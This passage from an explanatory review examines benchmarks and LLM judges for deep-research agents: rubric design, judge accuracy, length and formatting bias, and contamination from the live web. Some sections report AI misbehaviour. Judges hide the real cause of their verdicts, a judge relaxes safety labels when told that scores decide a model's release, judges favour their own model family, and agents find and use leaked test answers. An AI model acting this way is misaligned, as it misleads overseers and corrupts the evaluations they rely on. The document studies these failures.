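| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
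| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 41.7% | 25.3% |

Perplexity's first place on its own benchmark is a reason for suspicion, although two design choices worked against the company. It drew the requests from conversations that had gone badly for its product, and it revised tasks that were too easy for its agent. But it may have benefited from using tasks that reflect what its customers ask for, and from adding details based on patterns its staff had seen in successful requests to its agent. The best check would be for another group to write rubrics for the same tasks without seeing any agent's results.

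The top four systems in *DRACO* ranked in the same order with every judge, but the paper's claim that the ranking was stable does not hold for all systems. OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points with Gemini as the judge and lost by 9 points with Claude as the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini's agent by less than a point with Gemini as the judge and by almost 9 points with Claude. The judges seem to favor their own model families, but GPT-5.2, which belongs to neither family, gave Claude a 5-point lead, so favoritism may not explain all of the change.

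Weighting the criteria affected the results less than the choice of judge did, at least when Gemini did the grading. All seven systems ranked in the same order by unweighted pass rate as by weighted score.

According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, the highest published score by mid-2026 was 86.4%, by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran that test on its own model with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in a similar Anthropic test but 58.8% when the company OpenRouter tested it with a Gemini judge. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the two companies ran the model. Either way, the 86.4% can't be compared with the 70.5% in the table, so it is unclear how much of the improvement since February is real.

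### Consulting tasks with traps

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) uses human graders. In each of its 70 tasks, published in May by Deccan AI, an agent receives two to four files and must produce the kind of analysis a management consultant would deliver. Each task has about 15 yes/no checks, called verifiers. A former consultant from a major firm also scores the response from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, precision and format.

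Many of the files contain deliberate traps, which can expose mistakes that tests with clean data would miss. Two tables might use different units, or a footnote might contradict the main text. In other files, an agent will get a plausible but wrong answer if it takes a plain average where it needs a weighted one. In the Japan task, this could mean averaging the spending of people aged 65 to 74 and people over 85 without allowing for the different sizes of the two groups.

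If V is the percentage of verifiers passed and r is the average of the consultant's five scores, the combined score is:

score = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × (r ÷ 3) × 100, or 0 if any of the five scores is 0

A response that passes 80% of the verifiers and gets marks of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 from the consultant scores 80. A response with the same verifier result and marks of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 has the same average but scores zero. This severe penalty makes sense if the consultant gave the 0 for invented data, but it seems less reasonable if the 0 was for formatting.

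Asthana and colleagues also count a response as acceptable only if it has no zeros, passes at least 80% of the verifiers and scores an average of at least 2.5 from the consultant. The table's fourth column is calculated from their published figures.

| Agent | Average score | Responses with a zero | Average without those responses | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 61.4 | 7 of 70 | 68 | 11 of 70 |
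| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 52.6 | 21 of 70 | 75 | 9 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 38.5 | 29 of 70 | 66 | 9 of 70 |

OpenAI's agent came first because it had the fewest scores of zero. Among responses without a zero, Gemini's were better on average. The three agents produced almost the same number of acceptable responses, and for 45 of the 70 tasks, no agent produced an acceptable response.

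OpenAI's agent had exactly seven zeros on each of the five criteria, so Asthana and colleagues say that it fails "proportionally rather than catastrophically." But only seven of its responses had any zeros, so those seven must have scored zero on every criterion. They were complete failures, and some may have been technical.

Only OpenAI's lead over Claude was statistically significant. Two passages in the paper put Claude first and OpenAI last, apparently left over from an earlier version, but the results tables consistently show the opposite. Claude ran as an ordinary model with web search, while the other two were dedicated research agents. One consultant graded each response and a second reviewed the grades, so the study didn't measure how often two consultants would independently agree. The team plans to measure this in a larger second version.

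### What a rubric can miss or get wrong

A report earns no credit for a good point that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. If the writer expected demand scenarios in the Japan task, the CompareDR report built around consumer groups could lose points for omitting the scenarios and gain none for the groups.

Very specific criteria make this worse. A report that argued, with good evidence, that small cities are losing workers because of poor schools would fail the DeepResearch Bench II criterion about job-structure mismatch. A broader criterion would accept either explanation, but it would also accept a bad one unless the judge knew the subject. Han and colleagues warn that judge models may miss errors that only an expert would spot. DRACO avoids some of this problem by choosing tasks on which experts should agree. That makes the grading fairer, but it excludes many of the questions for which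 an unexpected approach would be most useful.

Rubrics may also reward a long list of facts over a good argument. A report could meet most of the 71 criteria in a DeepResearch Bench II task without explaining how the facts fit together. On ResearchRubrics, longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI tended to score higher, possibly because they contained more useful information. The correlations were weak (about 0.24 to 0.28), with length accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. On DRACO, OpenAI's o3 agent produced almost three times as much text as Perplexity's leading version but scored 18 points lower.

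The consulting results give some support to yes/no lists. Responses that passed more verifiers tended to get higher scores from the consultants (a correlation of 0.80), even though those scores covered reasoning and relevance. Part of the correlation could arise because consultants who notice a wrong figure lower their other marks too. But such a high correlation would be hard to explain if the verifiers measured nothing that consultants value.

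Criteria can also be wrong. An expert article may contain a mistake or go out of date, and a criterion based on it would penalize a correct report. Grading the article against its own criteria, as Li and colleagues did, can catch facts that a language model invented, but not the article's own errors. Having other experts review the criteria helps. In DRACO's final review, about 10% of the rubrics went back for revision even though two experts had already approved them. Criteria that nearly every strong agent fails are also worth checking, since some may be mistakes in the rubric rather than gaps in the reports.

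### Criteria written by language models

An hour of expert work per criterion is expensive, so many benchmarks use language models to write or draft the criteria. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who review a model's draft can become anchored to it, accepting its choice of what matters and correcting only the details. This could affect DRACO and DeepResearch Bench II, where experts worked from criteria that a model helped to write. Neither team compared its final criteria with a set that experts wrote from scratch, so the size of the effect is unknown.

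Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the wording of the experts' finished criteria and add examples. Agreement between the judge and people, measured by macro F1, fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56, not much better than guessing. Short examples written by people raised it by 1 to 3 points. The team thinks agreement fell because the model's additions changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria.

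This is good evidence against letting a model elaborate on criteria without checking the result, but weaker evidence against criteria that a model writes from the start. If the human graders used the original wording while the judge used the new one, they were assessing different things, and their agreement rate would likely be lower even if the new criteria were sensible. Having people grade the same reports with the rewritten criteria would settle this.

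Models can also learn to write better criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model trained on people's preferences between reports wrote criteria for each task. A research agent trained with those criteria did better on DeepResearch Bench than agents trained with criteria from GPT-5 or with a general set written by people for all tasks. Because the human set wasn't tailored to each task, the experiment shows the value of tailoring criteria and of learning from preferences, but not that a model can replace an expert who writes criteria for a particular question.

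## How reliable automatic judges and human experts are

A judge model that grades the same report on Japan's elderly consumers twice may mark the criterion "Estimates the size of each market" as met in one run and unmet in the next. Most of this random error averages out over enough criteria and reports. The judge may also pass the criterion too easily whenever a report has a neat table of figures, and grading more reports does not remove this systematic preference from the average.

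Running a judge repeatedly measures its random errors but misses any mistake it makes every time. For *FinResearchBench II*, a benchmark for financial research reports, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a judge three times on the same 6,625 criteria. The verdict changed at least once for 9% of them. Changes were somewhat more common for criteria about insight (10.0%) than for criteria about following instructions (6.9%).

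Agreement between two graders tells us something about accuracy, but mostly in one direction. If two graders give different yes/no verdicts on a criterion that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. So:

average accuracy of the two ≤ (1 + agreement rate) ÷ 2

If two graders agree on 80% of criteria, their average accuracy can't exceed 90%. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because two graders who agree on every criterion can make the same errors.

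### Checking one criterion at a time

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well judge models apply individual criteria. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 deep-research items, each pairing a report with one criterion. The criteria come from ResearchRubrics, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearcherBench, a set of 65 expert-written questions about AI research. Hired annotators and an internal group separately labeled whether the report in each item met the criterion. The team then rechecked every disagreement and chose the final label.

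The table gives balanced accuracy for six of the 18 judges and for people. "Logic" covers reasoning and cause and effect, and "facts" covers factual claims and evidence.

| Judge | Logic | Facts | Numbers | Format | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 94.6 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
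| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.9 | 86.3 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| Human annotators, average | – | – | – | – | 94.5 |

Most judges were weakest on logic or facts, although Gemini did best on logic. Llama, a small model from 2024, was barely better than random guessing.

The best judge, Gemini, and the human annotators look equally accurate, but the human figure largely follows from how the team made the final labels. When the two groups of annotators agreed, their shared label became the final one, so both were counted as correct. When they disagreed, one of them was right by definition. The groups agreed on 90.4% of items across the whole benchmark, which also includes items on coding agents, so their average raw accuracy had to be 95.2%, even if many of their shared labels were mistaken. Gemini did not have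 this advantage, and it was marked wrong on any item where it was right and both groups were wrong.

RuVerBench is therefore good evidence that the best judge applies clear criteria about as consistently as trained annotators. It doesn't show that either the judge or the annotators are correct 95% of the time. The verdicts also cover only whether a report meets the criteria, not whether its claims are true.

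The items are probably easier than those in a typical benchmark. Before labeling, the team removed criteria that called for a subjective preference, depended on missing information or combined several separate conditions. It removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as "use the most up-to-date information" where the task set no date. Removing them makes for a fair test of judges, but judges still have to rule on them in the original benchmarks. This may be one reason the judges in the ResearchRubrics study, which were also older, matched people much less well.

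Peng and colleagues found two common mistakes: judges gave full credit for partial evidence, and they added requirements that weren't in the criterion, such as a particular wording. The instructions may partly explain these mistakes. The annotators had training and nine decision rules, including one to reject a report that omitted a required qualifier. The judges got a much shorter prompt for deciding whether the report "adequately covers" the criterion. But changing the prompt didn't reliably help. On a fifth of the items, a stricter version changed six judges' scores by between −4.0 and +1.0 points, and a more flexible one by between −2.5 and +2.4.

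Different judges tend to make different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16% on average. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both make, unrelated mistakes would overlap by about 4%. Some items are therefore hard for all three, but most errors are made by only one judge, and a majority vote among different models should remove many of them. Having one judge vote repeatedly removes random errors but not the mistakes it makes every time. On reports, this helped only modestly, and nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes.

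### What judge errors do to a score

Suppose a judge is right 92% of the time on both met and unmet criteria, and an agent's reports truly meet 68% of the criteria. The judge recognizes most of the met criteria and wrongly accepts a few of the unmet ones:

0.92 × 68% + 0.08 × 32% = 65.1%

A second agent that meets 63% of the criteria gets 60.9%, so a true gap of 5 points becomes 4.2. In general, if the judge's error rates are the same for both agents:

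measured gap = true gap × (2 × balanced accuracy − 1)

A judge with a balanced accuracy of 92% shrinks the measured gap between agents by 16%, and one with 75% shrinks it by half. Errors of this kind make agents look more alike than they are, but don't change their order on average.

How high the scores are depends on how strict the judge is. The judges in the first three rows below all have a balanced accuracy of 92%.

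| Judge | Right on met criteria | Right on unmet criteria | Agent A (true 68%) | Agent B (true 63%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 92% | 92% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| Lenient | 97% | 87% | 70.1% | 65.9% |
| Strict | 87% | 97% | 60.1% | 55.9% |
| Even with A, lenient with B | 92% | 92% for A, 78% for B | 65.1% | 66.1% |

For the same reports, the lenient judge scores agent A 10 points higher than the strict judge does, so scores from different judges aren't comparable even if the judges are equally accurate. The first three judges each still put A ahead of B by 4.2 points. The last judge puts B ahead because it wrongly marks 22% of the unmet criteria in B's reports as met, but only 8% of those in A's. An error rate that differs between agents is much more likely to make a ranking wrong than a high error rate that is the same for every agent.

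Even random mistakes by a judge matter when it scores a single report. If the report is graded on 26 equally weighted criteria, about the average for ResearchRubrics, and the judge is right 92% of the time, its mistakes give the score a standard error of about 5 points. For the average score over 100 such reports, the standard error falls to about half a point, as long as the mistakes are unrelated.

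### Two judges on the same reports

In *Autorubric*, a paper on software for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judge models each grade three agents on all 931 criteria in ResearcherBench. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53, so by the formula above their average accuracy was at most 89%. RuVerBench takes some of its criteria from ResearcherBench, so comparing the two results suggests how much RuVerBench's filtering and stronger judges may have helped.

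The judges disagreed most often about critical analysis, differing on 27.9% of criteria that asked for it, compared with 14% to 15% of criteria about listing items or going into depth. These rates are approximate because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, and one criterion could belong to several groups. The difference makes sense, since it is easier for two readers to agree on whether a report names four markets than on whether it "critically evaluates" the assumptions behind them.

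The table adds the scores from the original ResearcherBench study, which used an older judge.

| Agent | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2% | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0% | 77.1% | 70.3% |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 44.1% |

All three judges ranked Grok last, but the order of Gemini and OpenAI is less certain. Gemini's lead was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219), and the original judge scored OpenAI slightly higher.

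Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient than Claude, the other newer judge, but the difference varied by agent. It gave OpenAI 15 more points, Gemini's agent 12 more and Grok only 4 more, which widened OpenAI's lead over Grok from 4 points under Claude to 15. Bias toward its own model family is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI gained the most. OpenAI's reports may have contained more near misses, which a more lenient judge would accept.

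### When experts disagree

Luan and colleagues compared three judge models with three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience. All six graded 4,052 items, each consisting of one report and one yes/no criterion.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| A judge model with an expert | 84.8% | 0.69 |
| Majority of judges with majority of experts | 90.4% | 0.81 |

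The judge models agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another, as in the RACE study. If each expert and judge model made mistakes independently, and equally often on met and unmet criteria, these agreement rates would imply that the experts were right about 89% of the time and the judge models about 94%.

That calculation holds only if the mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a report on Japan gives a precise figure for spending in 2050, based on a weak assumption. If experts and judge models both tend to rate precise figures as well supported, they will all accept the estimate, and their agreement will be high because they share the error. We can't tell from agreement rates alone whether a judge is more careful than the experts or makes the same mistakes.

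Researchers could test human experts and judge models by planting errors in reports. For example, they could take reports that treat household spending correctly, change some of them to treat it as spending per person, and count how often experts and judge models notice. Because the researchers know which reports they changed, the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's vote. This method works for errors of fact and calculation, but not for questions such as whether an argument is insightful.

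An automatic judge's agreement with human experts can depend heavily on the model used. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a small study of financial reports, eight experts graded 32 reports, four on each of eight companies, for comprehensiveness, coherence, assumptions and depth. GPT-5 agreed with the experts in 80% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 31%, although all three had the same guidance.

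The percentages seem to come from only 80 comparisons per judge, so GPT-5's true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 87%. Its lead over Gemini is also much smaller in correlation with the experts' grades (0.67 against 0.61) than in these percentages (80% against 54%). Claude was clearly worst on both measures. A newer Claude model did well on RuVerBench, so this result doesn't make Claude a poor judge in general, but it is a good reason to test a judge on the kind of report it will grade.

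In another small study, two experts who compared the same pair of research reports chose the same one 58% of the time, when random choices would match 50% of the time. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, used an automated system to run experiments and write the reports. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one pair, with five people assigned to each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of their choices and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

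Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks expert consensus better than a typical expert does, but the evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, and random guessing would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. With five votes per pair and 58% agreement, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match only 72% to 78% of individual choices, so no judge could have done much better than 68%.

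Experts can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they have different preferences. If they disagree on whether a report contains a figure, at least one has misread it. But if three prefer the Japan report with demand scenarios and two prefer the one with consumer groups, all five may have read both reports carefully and want different things. A judge that picks the report with scenarios matches the majority, but it would give the same verdict if the vote had been five to none. Where the split reflects real differences in what readers need, a judge that predicts the split would be more useful, and a benchmark could count the pair as nearly a tie.

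### Keeping only the criteria judges agree on

Luan and colleagues discarded criteria on which automatic judges disagreed. Language models first wrote 14,450 criteria based on reports from ten research products. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro then applied each criterion to all ten reports on its task. The three judges agreed on every report for 3,687 criteria, about a quarter of the total. From these, the team dropped the criteria that all ten reports passed or all ten failed, leaving 2,600 "gold" criteria.

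The comparison with the analysts gives this filter some support. The three judges and the three experts were each unanimous on 2,867 items, and the two groups gave the same verdict on 2,829 of them, or 98.7%. But the experts were divided on another 569 items where the judges were unanimous, so agreement among judges doesn't always mean that the answer is obvious to people. Luan and colleagues say that "gold" means reproducible and informative, not proven correct.

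The filter is also very strict. In the comparison with experts, the judges were unanimous on 85% of single items. If each of a criterion's ten reports independently had an 85% chance of a unanimous verdict, only about 20% of criteria would pass. Most of the discarded criteria may therefore have worked well on most reports and failed because of one or two borderline ones. Those reports can be the most informative, since they often only partly meet the criterion.

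The criteria left after filtering for agreement probably favor things that are easy to check. Judges changed their verdicts more often on insight than on instruction-following, and in the Autorubric study they disagreed more about critical analysis than about lists. The filter may therefore keep a criterion on whether a report on a company gives its profit margin, but remove one on whether it explains why the margin fell. Comparing the kinds of criteria before and after filtering would show how much this happens. Researchers could also score the agents by majority vote on all 14,450 criteria and see whether the ranking changes.

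Selecting criteria in this way also changes what a score means. Kimi came first with 70.0% on the 3,687 criteria and 58.6% on the 2,600, while Perplexity came last among the nine products in the published table, with 44.3% and 22.2%. The order of the products stayed the same, but the gap between first and last grew from 26 points to 36, because almost all the criteria removed in the second step were ones every report had passed. Neither of Perplexity's scores therefore measures what share of a good report its agent delivers.

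### Preferences for length, style, position and a model's own family

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measures whether judges prefer longer or more formatted answers. It uses pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length or only in formatting, so a fair judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or more formatted answer minus the share for the other one. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or more formatted answer.

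| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Style had the largest effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings, bullet points and similar formatting to the same content in plain prose. The formatting might have made the answers easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare the answers in 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

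Headings and tables are more useful in a report of several thousand words than in a short answer, so part of the preference for them would be reasonable there. It becomes a problem when formatting affects the marks for facts or analysis. RACE removes only the formatting of citations. A benchmark could convert whole reports to plain text before grading their content and use the original layout only for the presentation criteria. Scoring the same reports both ways would measure how much formatting affects the scores of long reports, which Soumik's short pairs can't.

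The effect of length varies by judge. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded answers that were nearly three times as long, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. All five judges chose a complete answer over a cut-off one in 88% to 100% of cases. On ResearchRubrics, longer reports scored somewhat higher, but possibly only because they covered more. A cleaner test would pad a report with repetition and count how many criteria change from unmet to met. Specific criteria should limit the effect of length, because more text on pension policy doesn't supply a missing figure for clothing.

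Position had only a small effect, at most 0.04, but Soumik measured it using pairs of identical answers. A judge can call these a tie just by detecting that the text matches, without comparing quality. Pairs of different long reports are a harder test. In CompareDR, the order of such reports sometimes changed the winner, so Wu and colleagues judge each pair in both orders. Grading one report at a time against a rubric avoids this problem.

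Soumik also combined the two-order method with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, and compared the verdicts with human preferences on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Agreement rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may come from requiring a judge to declare a tie when its choice changes with the order, because the human verdicts also include ties. The result is encouraging for chatbot answers, but it doesn't show that the method would help with long reports or current judges.

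Evidence from long reports is mixed on whether judges favor agents from their own model family. Luan and colleagues removed one judge at a time and ranked the agents again using the criteria on which the other two agreed. Gemini's agent stayed in third place without the Gemini judge, while ChatGPT fell one place when the GPT judge was removed, but only because it had been almost tied with Qwen. Luan and colleagues say these results don't fit systematic favoritism.

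This shows that the filtered scores are well protected from favoritism, but it provides little evidence about whether the judges favor certain agents. If GPT-5.4 passes a weak ChatGPT report on a criterion and the other two judges don't, the filter discards that criterion, which removes the sign of favoritism before the test begins. A better test would compare each judge's verdicts with the experts' on all the original criteria, separately for each agent.

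GPT-5 did not obviously favor OpenAI's agent when it graded financial reports for Haque and colleagues. On a scale from 1 to 4, it gave that agent 2.02, level with Grok and below Gemini and Perplexity, and it gave one firm's human analysts 2.84. The new judge for DeepResearch Bench also didn't favor its own model family enough to change the original ranking. These results don't rule out favoritism, because an agent can come last even with a judge that favors it if its reports are bad enough. To isolate the preference, people would first have to establish that two reports are equally good.

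### Reasons that leave out the real cause

A judge's explanations may not reveal such preferences, because they often leave out what changed the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of answers with made-up labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged.

On everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but the date never appeared in its explanations. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention the date either. Two open models often did cite the date on factual questions. It appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations, but that model's choices still shifted by 32 points. Labels attributing answers to experts, people or language models also affected the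 verdicts, but these labels almost never appeared in the explanations.

A judge can have good reason to prefer newer material. A report on Japan's population, for example, should use projections from 2026 rather than 1950. The judge's explanation should then mention the date, because a reader who sees only praise for the report's "clarity" can't tell that the date decided the result. The tests used short texts and older models, so the size of the effect may be different for a long report and a current judge. Researchers could still use the same method, swapping the dates or product names on two reports to see whether the verdict changes.

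Telling a judge what its grades will be used for can have a similar effect. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told a DeepSeek judge that high scores would lead to the tested model's release. The share of subtly harmful answers it labeled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, and its written reasoning never mentioned the release. They tested safety verdicts, not report quality, but a benchmark loses nothing by leaving such information out of the judge's instructions.

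### When the people who set the tasks grade the work

Most tests of judge models use outside experts, who have to guess what the person asking for a report would want. Epoch AI instead had the people who set the tasks grade the work by hand, using the standard they would apply to a colleague. In November 2026, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's combined benchmark index. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65% for both companies' previous models.

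Random errors by judges would not hide a gap that large. A judge with 92% balanced accuracy would shrink a 17-point gap to about 14 points. More likely, the index and the tasks measure different things. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. A judge could apply every criterion correctly and still miss a difference that matters to an employer if no criterion covers it.

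Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to human work that people had judged better. Because of that human judgment, this is more direct evidence of self-preference than a ranking of agents is. The finding is also a good reason not to let a model grade its own reports, particularly against reports written by people. Judge models don't always rate human work too low, since GPT-5 gave the financial analysts high marks, but in that study it wasn't comparing their reports with its own.

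People who hand-grade tasks they set themselves may favor the approach they had in mind, and one organization's tasks are a narrow sample of research work. Hand grading is also far too slow for the thousands of judgments a benchmark needs each time a new agent appears.

A practical compromise is to have people grade a sample of reports from every agent, without knowing which agent wrote them, and compute the judge's error rates separately for each agent. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 8% of one agent's unmet criteria and 22% of the other's. About 100 unmet criteria per agent would usually be enough to detect that difference, or roughly ten reports from each agent at 26 criteria per report.

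## Changing web pages, leaked answers and training on the criteria

Suppose two agents get the Japan task a month apart, and the national population institute replaces its projections in between. The first agent reports 39 million people over 65 in 2040 and the second reports 38 million. Each figure was correct on the day of the test, but the second report fails a criterion that contains the old number. The second agent may also have found a survey of older people's spending that didn't exist when the first one searched. The two scores therefore don't measure quite the same thing, even though the task and the rubric are the same.

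Scores can also rise because the answers have appeared online, or because developers have trained agents on rubrics like those in the test.

### Testing on the live web

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) designed the tasks in *LiveResearchBench* to account for changes to the web. They spent more than 1,500 hours on 100 tasks, with experts drafting the questions and checking the criteria. Some tasks have a blank for the date, which the benchmark fills in on the day of the test. One of these asks for a report for undergraduates on artistic styles from ancient civilizations up to that date.

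When the answer to a task changes over time, the rubric can't contain it. For a question about the US market for business AI services, one checklist item is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025, but the item doesn't include the correct figures. It won't go out of date, but a report with a wrong figure passes. DeepResearch Bench II does include answers in its criteria, and some of them will go out of date.

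The benchmark relies on citations to catch wrong figures. A judge with web access opens each cited page at grading time and checks all the claims that cite it together. This is still expensive, and the team reports results for only three of its 17 systems on two kinds of task. In market analyses, GPT-5 with web search averaged 65 citation errors per report, Grok-4 Deep Research 74, and Open Deep Research, an open-source multi-agent system, 92. Most errors were claims that the cited page didn't support. These are counts, so a report with more citations has more chances for errors.

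Open Deep Research nevertheless ranked first of the 17 on the average of four other scores, with 73.7 to GPT-5's 73.1. When two systems are that close, running one on a different day could reverse their order. Running both on the same day removes that problem, but commercial agents come with their own search engines, so the two systems may still find different pages.

### Fixed collections of pages

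In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 the questions and answers from BrowseComp and asked it to find pages supporting each clue. People checked those pages and, where the evidence fell short, looked for more. The team then searched for parts of each question and added pages from the results, so that agents would have to pick out the right ones.

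Because the pages were fixed, the team could change the search tool alone. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with an older keyword-based tool and 70.1% with a newer one that matches text by meaning, and it made fewer searches with the newer one. In a live test, readers could easily mistake a 14-point gain from a better search engine for an improvement in the model. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, so a fixed test can be harder or easier than the live web, depending on the search tool.

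The method keeps only 830 of BrowseComp's original 1,266 questions. The team dropped 137 because at least one necessary page failed to download. Either o3 had invented the address or the site was hard to scrape. For the remaining questions, o3 or an annotator could find evidence when they already knew the answer, so these questions may be easier than the ones removed.

Fixed collections are also harder to build for reports than for questions with one answer, where about six supporting documents per question are enough. For the Japan task, a collection built around demand scenarios might have nothing on home deliveries for people living alone, and an agent that focused on those deliveries would look worse because it lacked material. A fixed collection is better for comparing models or search tools, but someone choosing a product needs to know how it performs on the current web.

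### Fetching the sources again

Perplexity's *WANDR* lets agents search the live web. In each task, the agent collects many items and submits web pages as evidence for each. One task concerns former heads of research and development at drug companies. As soon as the agent finishes, the grader fetches the submitted pages, removes duplicate entries for the same person or company, and judges the rest.

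The grader therefore sees roughly what a reader would see, and a citation to an invented page gets no credit. But a page can change between the agent's visit and the grader's, so a correct claim can fail. Grading immediately makes this unlikely, but anyone who regrades the same submission a year later could get a different score, partly because of link rot. Saving a copy of each page when the agent opens it would help. If the saved copy supports the claim and the current page doesn't, the page has changed and the agent made no mistake.

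WANDR also records a failed grading run as an error instead of a zero, so some technical faults don't lower the scores. A full run makes paid calls to six providers, and Perplexity warns that it can be very expensive.

### Answers that agents can find online

An agent that searches the live web may find the test it is being given. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this on six sets of short-answer medical questions. They checked whether the agent's search results pointed to sites that host tests, whether the agent opened pages containing the question, and whether those pages also contained the answer.

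The table shows their results for Tongyi Deep Research. The share of leaked answers comes from dividing the team's published counts.

| Question set | Questions for which the agent found a leaked answer | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
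| Humanity's Last Exam (biomedical) | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Leaked answers explain very little of the gain from search on the hardest question sets. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, but the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. On MMLU, Medbullets and MedQA, the gains were so small that leaks could account for all of them. On MedMCQA, leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points gained, assuming the agent would otherwise have answered the leaked questions as well as it did without search.

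The agent used the answers it found. On MedMCQA, 19% of its provisional answers were correct just before it opened a page containing the answer, and 79% were correct just after. Part of that jump is an artifact, because the team counted a step as wrong if the agent hadn't yet given an answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no suspicious site appeared in the search results (20.8%). But the two groups may differ in difficulty, and the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions. Marking all three wrong would lower the score by 2 points.

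A high leak rate doesn't necessarily mean a much higher score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Restricting agents to respectable sources doesn't reliably prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked MedQA answers, but its leak rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

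Report benchmarks built from published work have a similar weakness. ReportBench forbids agents to cite the survey behind each task, but they could still find and read it. A leaked rubric could distort scores more, since it lists exactly what the judge will look for. WANDR keeps its scoring material out of the agent's workspace, but an agent could find the same material by searching, because it is in a public repository. The medical results don't show how often agents find such rubrics or how much they gain from them.

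### Blocking and correcting leaks

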